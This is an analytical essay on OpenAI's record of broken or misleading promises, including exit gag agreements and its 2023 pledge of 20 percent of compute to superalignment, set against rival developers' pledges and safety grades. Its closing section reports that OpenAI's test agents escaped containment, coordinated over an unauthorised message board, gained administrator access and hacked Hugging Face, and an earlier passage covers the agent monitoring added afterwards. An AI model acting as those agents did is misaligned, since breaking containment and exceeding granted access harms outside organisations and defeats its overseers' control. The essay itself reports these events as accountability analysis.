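OpenAI's worst failure of candour was over its exit agreements, which banned departing staff from criticising it. Their equity paperwork had said only that anyone who left must sign a "general release" within 60 days. The term usually means a waiver of legal claims, and few employees gave it much thought until they left and found that the release also contained the ban. According to Kelsey Piper, OpenAI gave people as little as seven days to sign, and its lawyer discouraged at least one of them from taking legal advice.

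These agreements made it very hard for outsiders to correct misplaced trust. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a laboratory after seeing serious problems there, and each has a 50% chance of speaking out if free to do so. The chance that all ten stay silent is about one in a thousand, so an observer who hears nothing can be fairly confident that they did not all see serious problems. But if all ten have signed a ban on criticism, they will stay silent whatever they saw, and the observer learns nothing from their silence. Until May 2024, people outside OpenAI did not know which of these situations they were in.

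Some former OpenAI employees had moved into jobs where others relied on their judgement of AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed people who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and the list was corrected as replies came in. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had not signed one. Beth Barnes, also of METR, said OpenAI had recently released her from hers. So OpenAI had not silenced everyone, but an official taking advice from a former OpenAI researcher could not tell whether that researcher was free to criticise the company.

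In the same 2022 reply, Karnofsky had written that he did not know whether OpenAI used such agreements and that he had not signed one. A critic later complained that he could have asked his contacts at the company. He was better placed to find out than most people, and he had good reason to try because he had vouched for OpenAI. But former employees who had signed could not have told him the truth without breaking the agreement.

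After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released them from the ban, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Its leaders said they had noticed the problem only in February 2024. But Piper found Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back, and similar pressure in exit papers from late April. Former staff still depended on OpenAI for permission to sell their shares, so a few may have held back criticism even after OpenAI released them.

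Any company that used such agreements would wrong its employees and keep useful information from the public. OpenAI's agreements did more damage than the same agreements would have done at a laboratory nobody trusted, because more people were relying on a good opinion of OpenAI that the silenced employees could have corrected. That greater harm is a reason to blame OpenAI more harshly, even for someone who holds every developer to the same standard.

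### The 80,000 Hours job board

About a month after the exit agreements came to light, a member of the safety community proposed on LessWrong that 80,000 Hours stop listing jobs at OpenAI. The post cited the agreements, the company's recklessness and its neglect of serious safety work. The writer accepted that some people might do good there, but only if they could keep their own priorities under pressure from the company. The writer argued that a public job board would mostly send people who knew too little about OpenAI to judge whether they could do that.

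The head of the job board agreed with much of this and had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But they explained that the board existed to show readers where they could do useful work, and that a listing did not endorse the employer. They said the few OpenAI roles still listed seemed like good opportunities.

Critics replied that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intended. They had some reason to think so, since as recently as February 2024 a staff member had written that a job at a leading laboratory could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". One critic asked whether the job board would advertise for an environmental manager at British Petroleum, who might do good work while helping the company carry on as before. Another organiser considered telling newcomers not to trust 80,000 Hours until it added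 a warning to the listings.

A warning under each OpenAI vacancy would have been a sensible compromise. Inherited trust causes trouble mostly because qualifications get lost as it passes from one party to another, and a warning there would have reached readers as they applied. 80,000 Hours knew things about OpenAI that had changed its own mind, and an applicant deciding whether to move there would want to know them too.

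Much of the dispute was about ending a favour, though it can look as if the community was holding OpenAI to a higher standard. For years, people had given OpenAI free recruits and the benefit of the doubt, neither of which they would have given an ordinary technology company. According to the proposal, OpenAI had had its chance to be "taken on faith" and had failed. An organisation that loses such an advantage may feel penalised, even though people have only begun to treat it as they treat everyone else.

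The writer asked more of OpenAI than of a newcomer in one way, by setting a high bar for regaining trust. Another safety team or apology from Altman would not be enough, though his departure might be. This is reasonable as a prediction about OpenAI. The writer would have preferred 80,000 Hours to drop Anthropic's vacancies as well as OpenAI's, but admitted that the case against Anthropic's was weaker.

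### Paul Christiano's return

When OpenAI appointed Christiano to the nonprofit's board in September 2026, it again chose someone the safety community trusted. He was also one of the two housemates in the 2017 disclosure. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", so it clearly hoped to gain some credibility from him. Christiano tried to limit that by stating that joining was not an endorsement. Open Philanthropy had also qualified its support in 2017, but less bluntly.

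A disclaimer helps only the people who read it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, although he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Someone who saw only the headline would learn that a safety official had joined OpenAI's board but would not learn that he had reservations.

Christiano is still a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, but because of his new role he will take no part there in anything concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluation. That is the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but the government loses one of its most experienced judges of whether OpenAI's models are safe.

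## The promise of 20 percent of compute for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI promised safety researchers 20 percent of its compute, with a deadline. This was a more definite offer than a trusted director.

### The wording of July 2023

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever stated the promise twice in the announcement. In the opening paragraph, they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they said the compute would go towards "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years. They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

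The four years end in July 2027, but most of the other terms are less clear. "To date" limits the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. "Secured" might mean only the chips it was already using, or also chips it had reserved. "This effort" might mean the new team or all of OpenAI's work on the problem. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

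Many readers overlooked the words "to date" and so described a much bigger promise than the one OpenAI had made. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN 14*, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, opposed the whole plan but also thought the team would get 20 percent of the company's compute. A year later, the senators who wrote to Altman asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources".

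### How large the promise was

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and could use that amount in a year. On the narrowest reading, it owed 20 units in total, or 5 units a year if it spread them evenly over four years.

That amount soon becomes a tiny share of a fast-growing company's compute. Shortly after the announcement, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that training compute had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's yearly compute grew at that rate from 100 units, it would reach 420 units in the first year and about 31,100 in the fourth. The whole 20 units would be less than 0.1 percent of that fourth year's compute.

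The table compares three readings, assuming the same growth.

| What OpenAI promised | Units over four years | Share of all its compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 compute in total | 20 | 0.05 percent |
| 20 percent of the 2023 compute every year | 80 | 0.2 percent |
| 20 percent of all its compute every year | About 8,140 | 20 percent |

The largest of these promises is about 400 times the smallest. The gap may be smaller, because the commenter's growth rate was for training compute, not for everything a company does with its chips. But even if OpenAI's compute only doubled each year, 20 units would be about 0.7 percent of what it used over the four years, far less than a fifth.

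The promise was still generous by the standards of 2023. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike's remark that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which was true for research that earned no money. But OpenAI was promising a fixed amount while expecting to grow very fast, and it knew its own plans much better than its readers did. It stated the limit both times, so it didn't lie about the size of the promise. Readers who imagined a fifth of the company working on alignment until 2027 had misread it, though OpenAI could easily have prevented the mistake by giving an example.

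### The evidence from the superalignment team

Kahn's article of May 2024 has the most detailed evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver the promised compute. OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers could ask for extra compute, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, the superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20 percent and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

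Six is a good number of sources for a team that had roughly 25 members at the end. All six were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and some may have been repeating what colleagues told them. They probably knew more about what their own team received than about how much compute OpenAI had altogether, but the shortfall they described was large enough to notice without an exact total.

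The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that one source is right, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the promise. If the trouble mostly came later, the likely reason is that the team lost Sutskever, who never returned to work after Altman came back. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Neither explanation excuses OpenAI, because a promise of compute means little if the team still needs someone influential to secure it.

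Leike, the only named witness, wrote on X when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

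Leike had co-written the promise and led the team that was waiting for the compute, so few people were better placed to know whether OpenAI kept it. But in these posts he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the promise, and his word "sometimes" is milder than what Kahn's sources described. Sutskever's departure message was friendlier. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but he had not worked with the team for about six months, so his confidence is weak evidence about its compute.

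A more exact figure appears in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman, which was filed in June and alleges that OpenAI dedicated only 1 to 2 percent of its compute to the problem. The figure comes from an April New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people about Altman. The *Complaint* doesn't say how many of them supported the figure. It attributes the claim that most of the team's compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips" to a single researcher on the team. It also dates the promise to 2022, a year too early, so its account should be read with some caution.

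The 1 or 2 percent and the promised 20 percent may be shares of different totals, so the shortfall may be smaller than it looks. On an even schedule, OpenAI owed 5 units in the first year, where a unit is 1 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the team lasted only about ten months of that year. If the team got 1 or 2 percent of the secured compute, it received 1 or 2 units, and OpenAI was far behind. If it got 1 or 2 percent of everything OpenAI used that year, and compute was growing 4.2-fold, it received between 4 and 8 units, and OpenAI was roughly on schedule. If compute only doubled, the team received between 2 and 4 units, which is somewhat short. Nobody can tell which of these happened without knowing which total the 1 or 2 percent refers to.

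The claim about old chips is also less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, and those chips were bound to become its older ones as new ones arrived. A team given the worst of them would still have a fair complaint, since a slow chip does less work per hour than a fast one.

The refusals are harder to justify. If OpenAI was on schedule, McGrew could have told the team when to expect the rest of the compute. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year, it should have said so at the start, because researchers would have planned different experiments, and some might have taken a different job.

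### OpenAI's answer to the senators

After Leike left, OpenAI told the remaining members of the team that it was reassigning them within the company. Goldman and Kahn noted a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of wider research efforts. OpenAI could still keep its promise by giving the compute to whoever took over the work, unless it had promised the compute specifically to that team.

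OpenAI took the second view in its reply to the senators that summer, and went further. It wrote that it had committed "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period". It said this commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that the company was still upholding it. Altman posted the same thing on X.

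A critic on LessWrong called this "straightforward gaslighting". OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and as far as the critic knew, everyone, including OpenAI employees, had understood the compute to be for the team. In a later clarification, the critic quoted the longer passage from the announcement and accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to a single team. But the critic still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come.

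The clarification is right that OpenAI didn't promise the full 20 percent to the superalignment team, because it said it expected "many teams to contribute" to the problem. Still, OpenAI had called the team its main bet on basic research, so it would be strange if the team's fair share had been very small.

OpenAI's case is much weaker on what kind of work the promise covered. Superintelligence alignment concerns only systems much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. "AI safety" includes all of that existing work. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to do much of it anyway, so if all of it counts, OpenAI may have promised very little beyond what it was already going to do.

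The line between the two subjects isn't sharp. The announcement also said that researchers could study many of the problems of superintelligence on today's models, so an experiment on a current model could count if it was about controlling smarter systems later. When Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in May 2024, they emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about controlling future ones. They may have been right that this is the better way to make AI safe, but adopting it would have changed what the compute was for, and OpenAI should have announced the change instead of telling the senators that it had always meant this.

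OpenAI's reply also said "a multi-year period" instead of four years, and the only sign that the promise didn't cover compute OpenAI bought later was the phrase "we had secured". The critic thought this wording was nearly the most misleading OpenAI could have chosen, because the senators had asked about 20 percent of its computing resources and could easily have taken the answer to be yes. A short correction would have made OpenAI look less generous, but the senators would have known what it had promised.

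### Later figures

Musk's lawsuit brought OpenAI's leaders and former staff into court in 2026, but nobody seems to have testified about what share of the company's compute went to safety. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She wanted them to focus on whether OpenAI had violated its charitable mission, and its 2023 compute budgets were only loosely related to that.

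The testimony most relevant to this promise came from Rosie Campbell, a former employee. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving its AGI Readiness team and would disband the superalignment team too. She may have conflated two events, since press reports put the end of the superalignment team in May of that year. Campbell left because she saw no other openings at OpenAI for the work she wanted to do, and she testified that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work. Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI cut back some of its long-term safety work, but it doesn't show how much compute the rest received.

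A different 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI started a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the system added about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covered. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add about 2 percent to the total.

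That could still be more than OpenAI promised in 2023. Suppose again that its compute only doubled each year from 100 units, reaching 1,600 in the fourth year. If the monitoring covered a tenth of that for the whole year, it would use 32 units, more than the entire pledge on the narrowest reading. Under the wording OpenAI gave the senators, it could count all 32 units as safety and say it had kept its promise.

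It is doubtful whether the monitoring would count toward the promise as originally worded. It serves one of the superalignment team's aims, since Leike and Sutskever wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. But they had promised the compute for solving a research problem, and a company has to monitor its agents every day whether or not anyone is making progress on that problem. Some of the work of developing and testing the monitors might count, but running them routinely should not.

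### What would prove or disprove a breach

The compute promise is easier to test than anything else OpenAI's critics rely on. No accounts could show whether OpenAI has benefited humanity or whether Anthropic is "value-aligned". To test the compute promise, OpenAI would need to disclose how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, how much it had since spent on superintelligence alignment, and which projects it counted as alignment work. The first number is more than three years old, so it can't be much of a trade secret any more. If OpenAI still wanted to hide it, an outside auditor could check the records and publish only the percentage.

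The auditor would have to settle details such as whether to count hours of chip use or calculations performed, and whether to include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. These choices could change the answer if OpenAI had spent 18 or 22 percent, but they would matter much less if it had spent 2 percent.

If the total is still below 20 percent in July 2027, OpenAI will have broken its promise on any reasonable reading. Until then, it can say the rest is on its way. Catching up would also take little of its compute. If OpenAI had delivered only 5 of its 20 units by the start of the fourth year, the other 15 would be about 1 percent of that year's compute if its compute had doubled every year, and about 0.05 percent if it had grown 4.2-fold every year. OpenAI could therefore probably still keep the promise to the letter, and it may have done so already. Critics who say it has definitely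 broken its word are claiming more than anyone outside the company can know.

They have a better case that the announcement was misleading when OpenAI made it. Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating" the compute, as though the company had already decided to. If nobody had worked out when the team would get it or what would count towards it, then OpenAI was taking credit for a decision it hadn't really made. Budgets and messages from the summer of 2023 would show what its leaders intended, so this can be tested before 2027.

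The evidence that OpenAI had no plan to deliver the compute is weak so far. Only one of Kahn's sources spoke about the missing schedule, and OpenAI's leaders could have had a plan that they never showed the team. But OpenAI has had more than two years since Kahn's article to show that it had a plan, which would have answered much of the criticism. Its silence is some evidence that there was no plan, though a company fighting several lawsuits may have other reasons for keeping old budgets private.

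### Who relied on the promise

OpenAI clearly wanted recruits to consider the promise, since the announcement was partly a job advertisement. Right after promising the compute, Leike and Sutskever wrote that they were looking for excellent researchers and engineers. They ended by telling people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that it was "your time to make the switch". Machine learning researchers need compute to do their work, so the compute was part of what OpenAI was offering them.

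It's much less clear how many people joined because of the promise. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had moved to the new one, and many of them would presumably have kept working with him anyway. No former member seems to have said publicly that the 20 percent was the deciding factor. But it would be surprising if it had influenced nobody, and on Scanlon's account someone who wanted the assurance could have a complaint even if they would have joined without it.

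Providing the compute late wouldn't make it up to these recruits. In December 2023 the team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. A researcher who gave up another job to work on those ideas wouldn't benefit if OpenAI used the missing compute for other people's projects in 2027, long after the team had gone. So OpenAI may have wronged some of its recruits even if it eventually keeps its promise to the public.

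The promise also improved OpenAI's reputation in the safety community. Soon after OpenAI made it, one forum commenter cited it as a sign that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had already been worthwhile. The comment about 4.2-fold growth was a reply to this commenter, so a careful reader could see from the start that the promise was smaller than it sounded.

There is less evidence that officials relied on the promise. The senators put it first in their letter, but they wrote two months after Kahn's article and were checking on the promise rather than trusting it. Nobody seems to have shown that a legislator or regulator dropped a proposed rule because OpenAI had promised this compute.

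Florida has since cited the promise as evidence of how Altman runs the company, along with an email in which Leike told the board that alignment and safety were "coming third", behind products and research on making AI more capable. But the first count of its lawsuit lists ten unfair practices, nearly all about the dangers of ChatGPT to its users, and the compute promise isn't one of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it kept its experimental models under strict control during tests. A state can disprove a statement like that by showing what happened in July 2026, but OpenAI still has until July 2027 to deliver the compute.

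## One standard for all, and how other developers' pledges and records compare

People who want a single standard for all AI developers think critics should judge a developer by how dangerous its models are and how carefully it handles them, and disregard its promises. They start from the fact that if an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and breaks into a hospital's records, the patients lose the same privacy whether or not the laboratory once promised to spend a fifth of its compute on alignment.

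A safety standard exists to protect people like those patients, most of whom have never read a safety pledge. If the standard rose with every promise, critics would ask least of the developer that had promised nothing, which may well be the one that thinks least about safety. Conduct is also easier to establish than the meaning of a pledge. It is easier to find out whether a company tested a model before releasing it than to settle whether Anthropic is "close" to AGI in the Charter's sense, which lawyers could argue about for years.

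Soares came close to this view in 2022, when he objected to OpenAI's work for the same reasons he objected to its rivals'. In Rob Bensinger's paraphrase, Soares wanted OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, FAIR and Google Brain to pause research that brought AGI closer, or at least stop publishing it, and believed any one of them could do good by pausing alone. He had disliked how OpenAI was founded, but he regarded that as "a sunk cost" and preferred to assess its current state and future options.

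Soares still rated the companies differently. He thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were unusually careful by the standards of the field and that FAIR and Google Brain were not. He also saw the Charter as a good sign about OpenAI's internal culture. But anyone who treats such a pledge as evidence that a company takes safety seriously must also count a failure to keep it against the company.

Altman accepts heavy scrutiny because OpenAI's work is so important. That reason also fits a single standard for all developers. The work of Google DeepMind and Anthropic is about as important, so by his reasoning they deserve as much scrutiny as OpenAI.

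Critics who care about promises can reply that a broken promise helps predict what a company will do next, as it did for laboratory A. Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a frontier developer. An official who lets a company supervise its own tests of a dangerous model has to guess how the company will behave when nobody is watching, and its record of keeping promises is one of the few things the official can check.

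This is a good reply, but people who want a single standard can accept it. They can trust any company's word less after it breaks a pledge, whether the company is OpenAI or Meta. They can also give the broken pledge less weight as better evidence arrives. If an independent auditor had watched OpenAI's last ten tests and found them careful, the official would learn very little about the eleventh from what happened to OpenAI's 2023 compute promise.

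### What the other developers promised

On safety in general, most of OpenAI's rivals promised at least as much as it did. This weakens the argument of critics who say OpenAI's promises set it apart, because that argument depends on its rivals having promised less.

In July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's compute promise, seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but Musk's xAI never did. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point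 out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and others went further. They agreed to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Like the Charter's clause, this was a commitment to stop under certain conditions, but those conditions concerned the danger of a company's own model rather than a rival's progress.

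According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety twice a year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

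Google DeepMind has updated its safety policy to cover more dangers, including manipulation by AI and models that pursue the wrong goals. But the index's reviewers asked it to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", and thought it was unclear who in the company could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Google DeepMind also moved away from an earlier ban on military uses of its AI, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

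Meta told the White House it would protect its models from theft, but by the end of 2024 it had published nothing to show that it did. The omission matters less because Meta was then letting anyone download its main models for free. The index's reviewers complained, more seriously, that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from such agreements two years earlier.

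After signing in Seoul, xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI missed that deadline. xAI has since published a fuller policy, but the index's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its danger limits to any decision about releasing a model. They also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

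Under OpenAI's policy of this kind, the Preparedness Framework, the company is supposed to stop developing a model further once the model reaches a critical level of ability in hacking, AI research, or biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it would review the policy at least once a year and add safeguards for critical models before it had one. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the policy for 17 months, although it had already judged its Astra model critical in hacking. OpenAI did pause some work on Astra while it improved security. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second, narrower policy to comply with California's AI safety law, which lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own published policy. The law applies to the narrower policy, so OpenAI faces less legal risk if it breaks promises that appear only in the older one.

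OpenAI's record on pausing looks much like its rivals'. Its promises to stop competing with a safer project and to set aside a fixed amount of compute for alignment are more unusual. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones included anything similar. A critic can therefore hold OpenAI to those two promises without ignoring an equal promise by another developer. But anyone who complains only that OpenAI promised to be safe and then cut corners should make the same complaint about at least three other companies.

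### How the companies score

Two studies have compared the companies' safety records in detail. Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 signatories had kept the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red-teaming, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76 percent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

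The index is broader and depends more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies on the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, with an A worth 4 points, instead of ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

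| Developer | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0 percent | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3 percent | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7 percent (Google as a whole) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7 percent | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |

The average signatory met 53.3 percent of the White House indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. Of the four other companies in the index, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

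OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator in the first column, which means little when the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements. Its lead over the average is too large to dismiss for that reason. But Wang and colleagues could measure only what companies disclosed, and they gave a company credit for a good step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Most of the commitments did not require a company to publish evidence, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

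A different weakness of the index is that the institute publishing it campaigns for slower AI development and scores companies partly on whether they answered its survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the gap between OpenAI and xAI, but they might affect the much smaller gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Another indicator covers the Seoul commitments, so the index takes some account of pledges even though it focuses fairly heavily on conduct.

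Both studies also rely on public evidence, which can miss a lot. OpenAI led the index's risk assessment category for its broad testing and its work with outside testers. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages for three weeks on a board they were not supposed to have, and OpenAI had not understood what this meant.

### Whether OpenAI gets more criticism than its record warrants

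A fairly careful company with very powerful models is more of a threat than a careless one with weak models, so criticism shouldn't depend only on these scores. If it did, OpenAI would get less of it than Meta or xAI. Suppose critics multiplied the danger of a developer's models by how far its grade falls short of an A. OpenAI falls short by 1.72 points and xAI by 3.35, so OpenAI would deserve more criticism than xAI if its models were about twice as dangerous. The grades aren't exact enough for real calculations of this kind, but OpenAI could rank near the top on safety and still fairly receive more criticism than almost any other developer.

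Nobody seems to have counted how much criticism each developer gets, so people who think OpenAI gets too much have to argue from examples, of which there are plenty. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described a long dossier by the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project on the governance, leadership and culture of OpenAI alone. Much of it had already appeared in the press. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California sued, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI employee answering critics on a forum remarked that the company "has no shortage of critical press".

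Most of these examples have explanations that don't involve OpenAI's promises. The eight states allege that ChatGPT hurt children and gave adults dangerous advice, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more such cases than a less popular one. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the first of these suits in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. Any company that did this would deserve to be sued, whatever its founders had promised.

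The dossier was influenced more by OpenAI's history, since its compilers wrote it while OpenAI was trying to loosen its nonprofit structure. But they wrote that all the companies leading the race to AGI should meet "exceptionally high standards". The Midas Project had also publicised xAI's missed deadline a month earlier.

Google DeepMind would be the best comparison for OpenAI. It also trains some of the world's most capable models, its parent company reaches billions of people, and it scored slightly lower than OpenAI in both studies. A researcher could count the critical articles, lawsuits and forum posts about each company over the same two years, leaving out anything about an event or product that only one of them had. If OpenAI still attracted twice as much criticism, its history would be a likely reason, though Altman's fame might be another. OpenAI probably does attract more criticism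 than Google DeepMind overall, but without such a count nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from ChatGPT.

### Anthropic as a test of the critics

How critics judge Anthropic can show whether they are applying a principle or merely dislike OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and like OpenAI it attracted staff and goodwill by presenting itself as careful. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause whether or not other developers did.

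Critics who think a company deserves harsher judgement for abandoning a pledge should have judged Anthropic harshly too, even though it gets better safety grades than OpenAI, and many of them did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade but asked it to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

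The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. People have similarly complained that OpenAI says one thing about safety and does another. Critics who cared only about bad conduct could more easily have criticised xAI, which had a failing grade.

There were also good reasons, unrelated to its pledges, to choose Anthropic that month. It had just released a model that set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, so by a standard applied equally to all developers it deserved as much attention as anyone. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and a warning would reach investors as they were deciding whether to buy. The statement therefore doesn't prove that critics punish companies for breaking pledges, but it is strong evidence against the suspicion that they save their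 harshest words for OpenAI.

Some of OpenAI's harshest critics had been even-handed long before this. In 2022 Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly praised OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, even though they disagreed with the plan. Bensinger, who wrote up their message, said they wanted to challenge Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own.

Critics were sometimes harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI. The institute said four companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had weakened their pause pledges, but in its main recommendations it asked only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", although Anthropic had lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic still got a higher grade than OpenAI in the category that covers military use, a B- compared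 with a C.

In other cases, critics were easier on Anthropic. The writer who in 2024 wanted 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI thought the case against Anthropic was weaker. That was reasonable while Anthropic still had its pause commitment, but anyone who held that view because of the commitment should have reconsidered in February 2026.

The way each company changed its commitments also matters. Anthropic published a new version of its policy, which readers could compare with the old one. OpenAI told the senators that its compute promise had always meant something broader than its announcement suggested. Critics who think a company should admit a change openly have a reason to blame OpenAI more. But giving notice of a change is enough only if the original commitment was a plan rather than a promise. If Anthropic's commitment was a promise, someone who joined because Anthropic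 said it would stop alone if necessary has much the same complaint as a researcher who joined OpenAI for the compute.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, it emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. The incidents differed a great deal, so any difference in how people reacted to the three companies does not reliably show the effect of OpenAI's history.

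Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's incident "arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication, and impact". The group had fought OpenAI's restructuring, but the details support its judgement. Anthropic's and Meta's models could reach outside systems because of mistakes in the test set-up, which the group attributed to an outside contractor, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way past the barriers. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The problem also spread into the training of a model, so OpenAI risked reinforcing the bad behaviour in that model.

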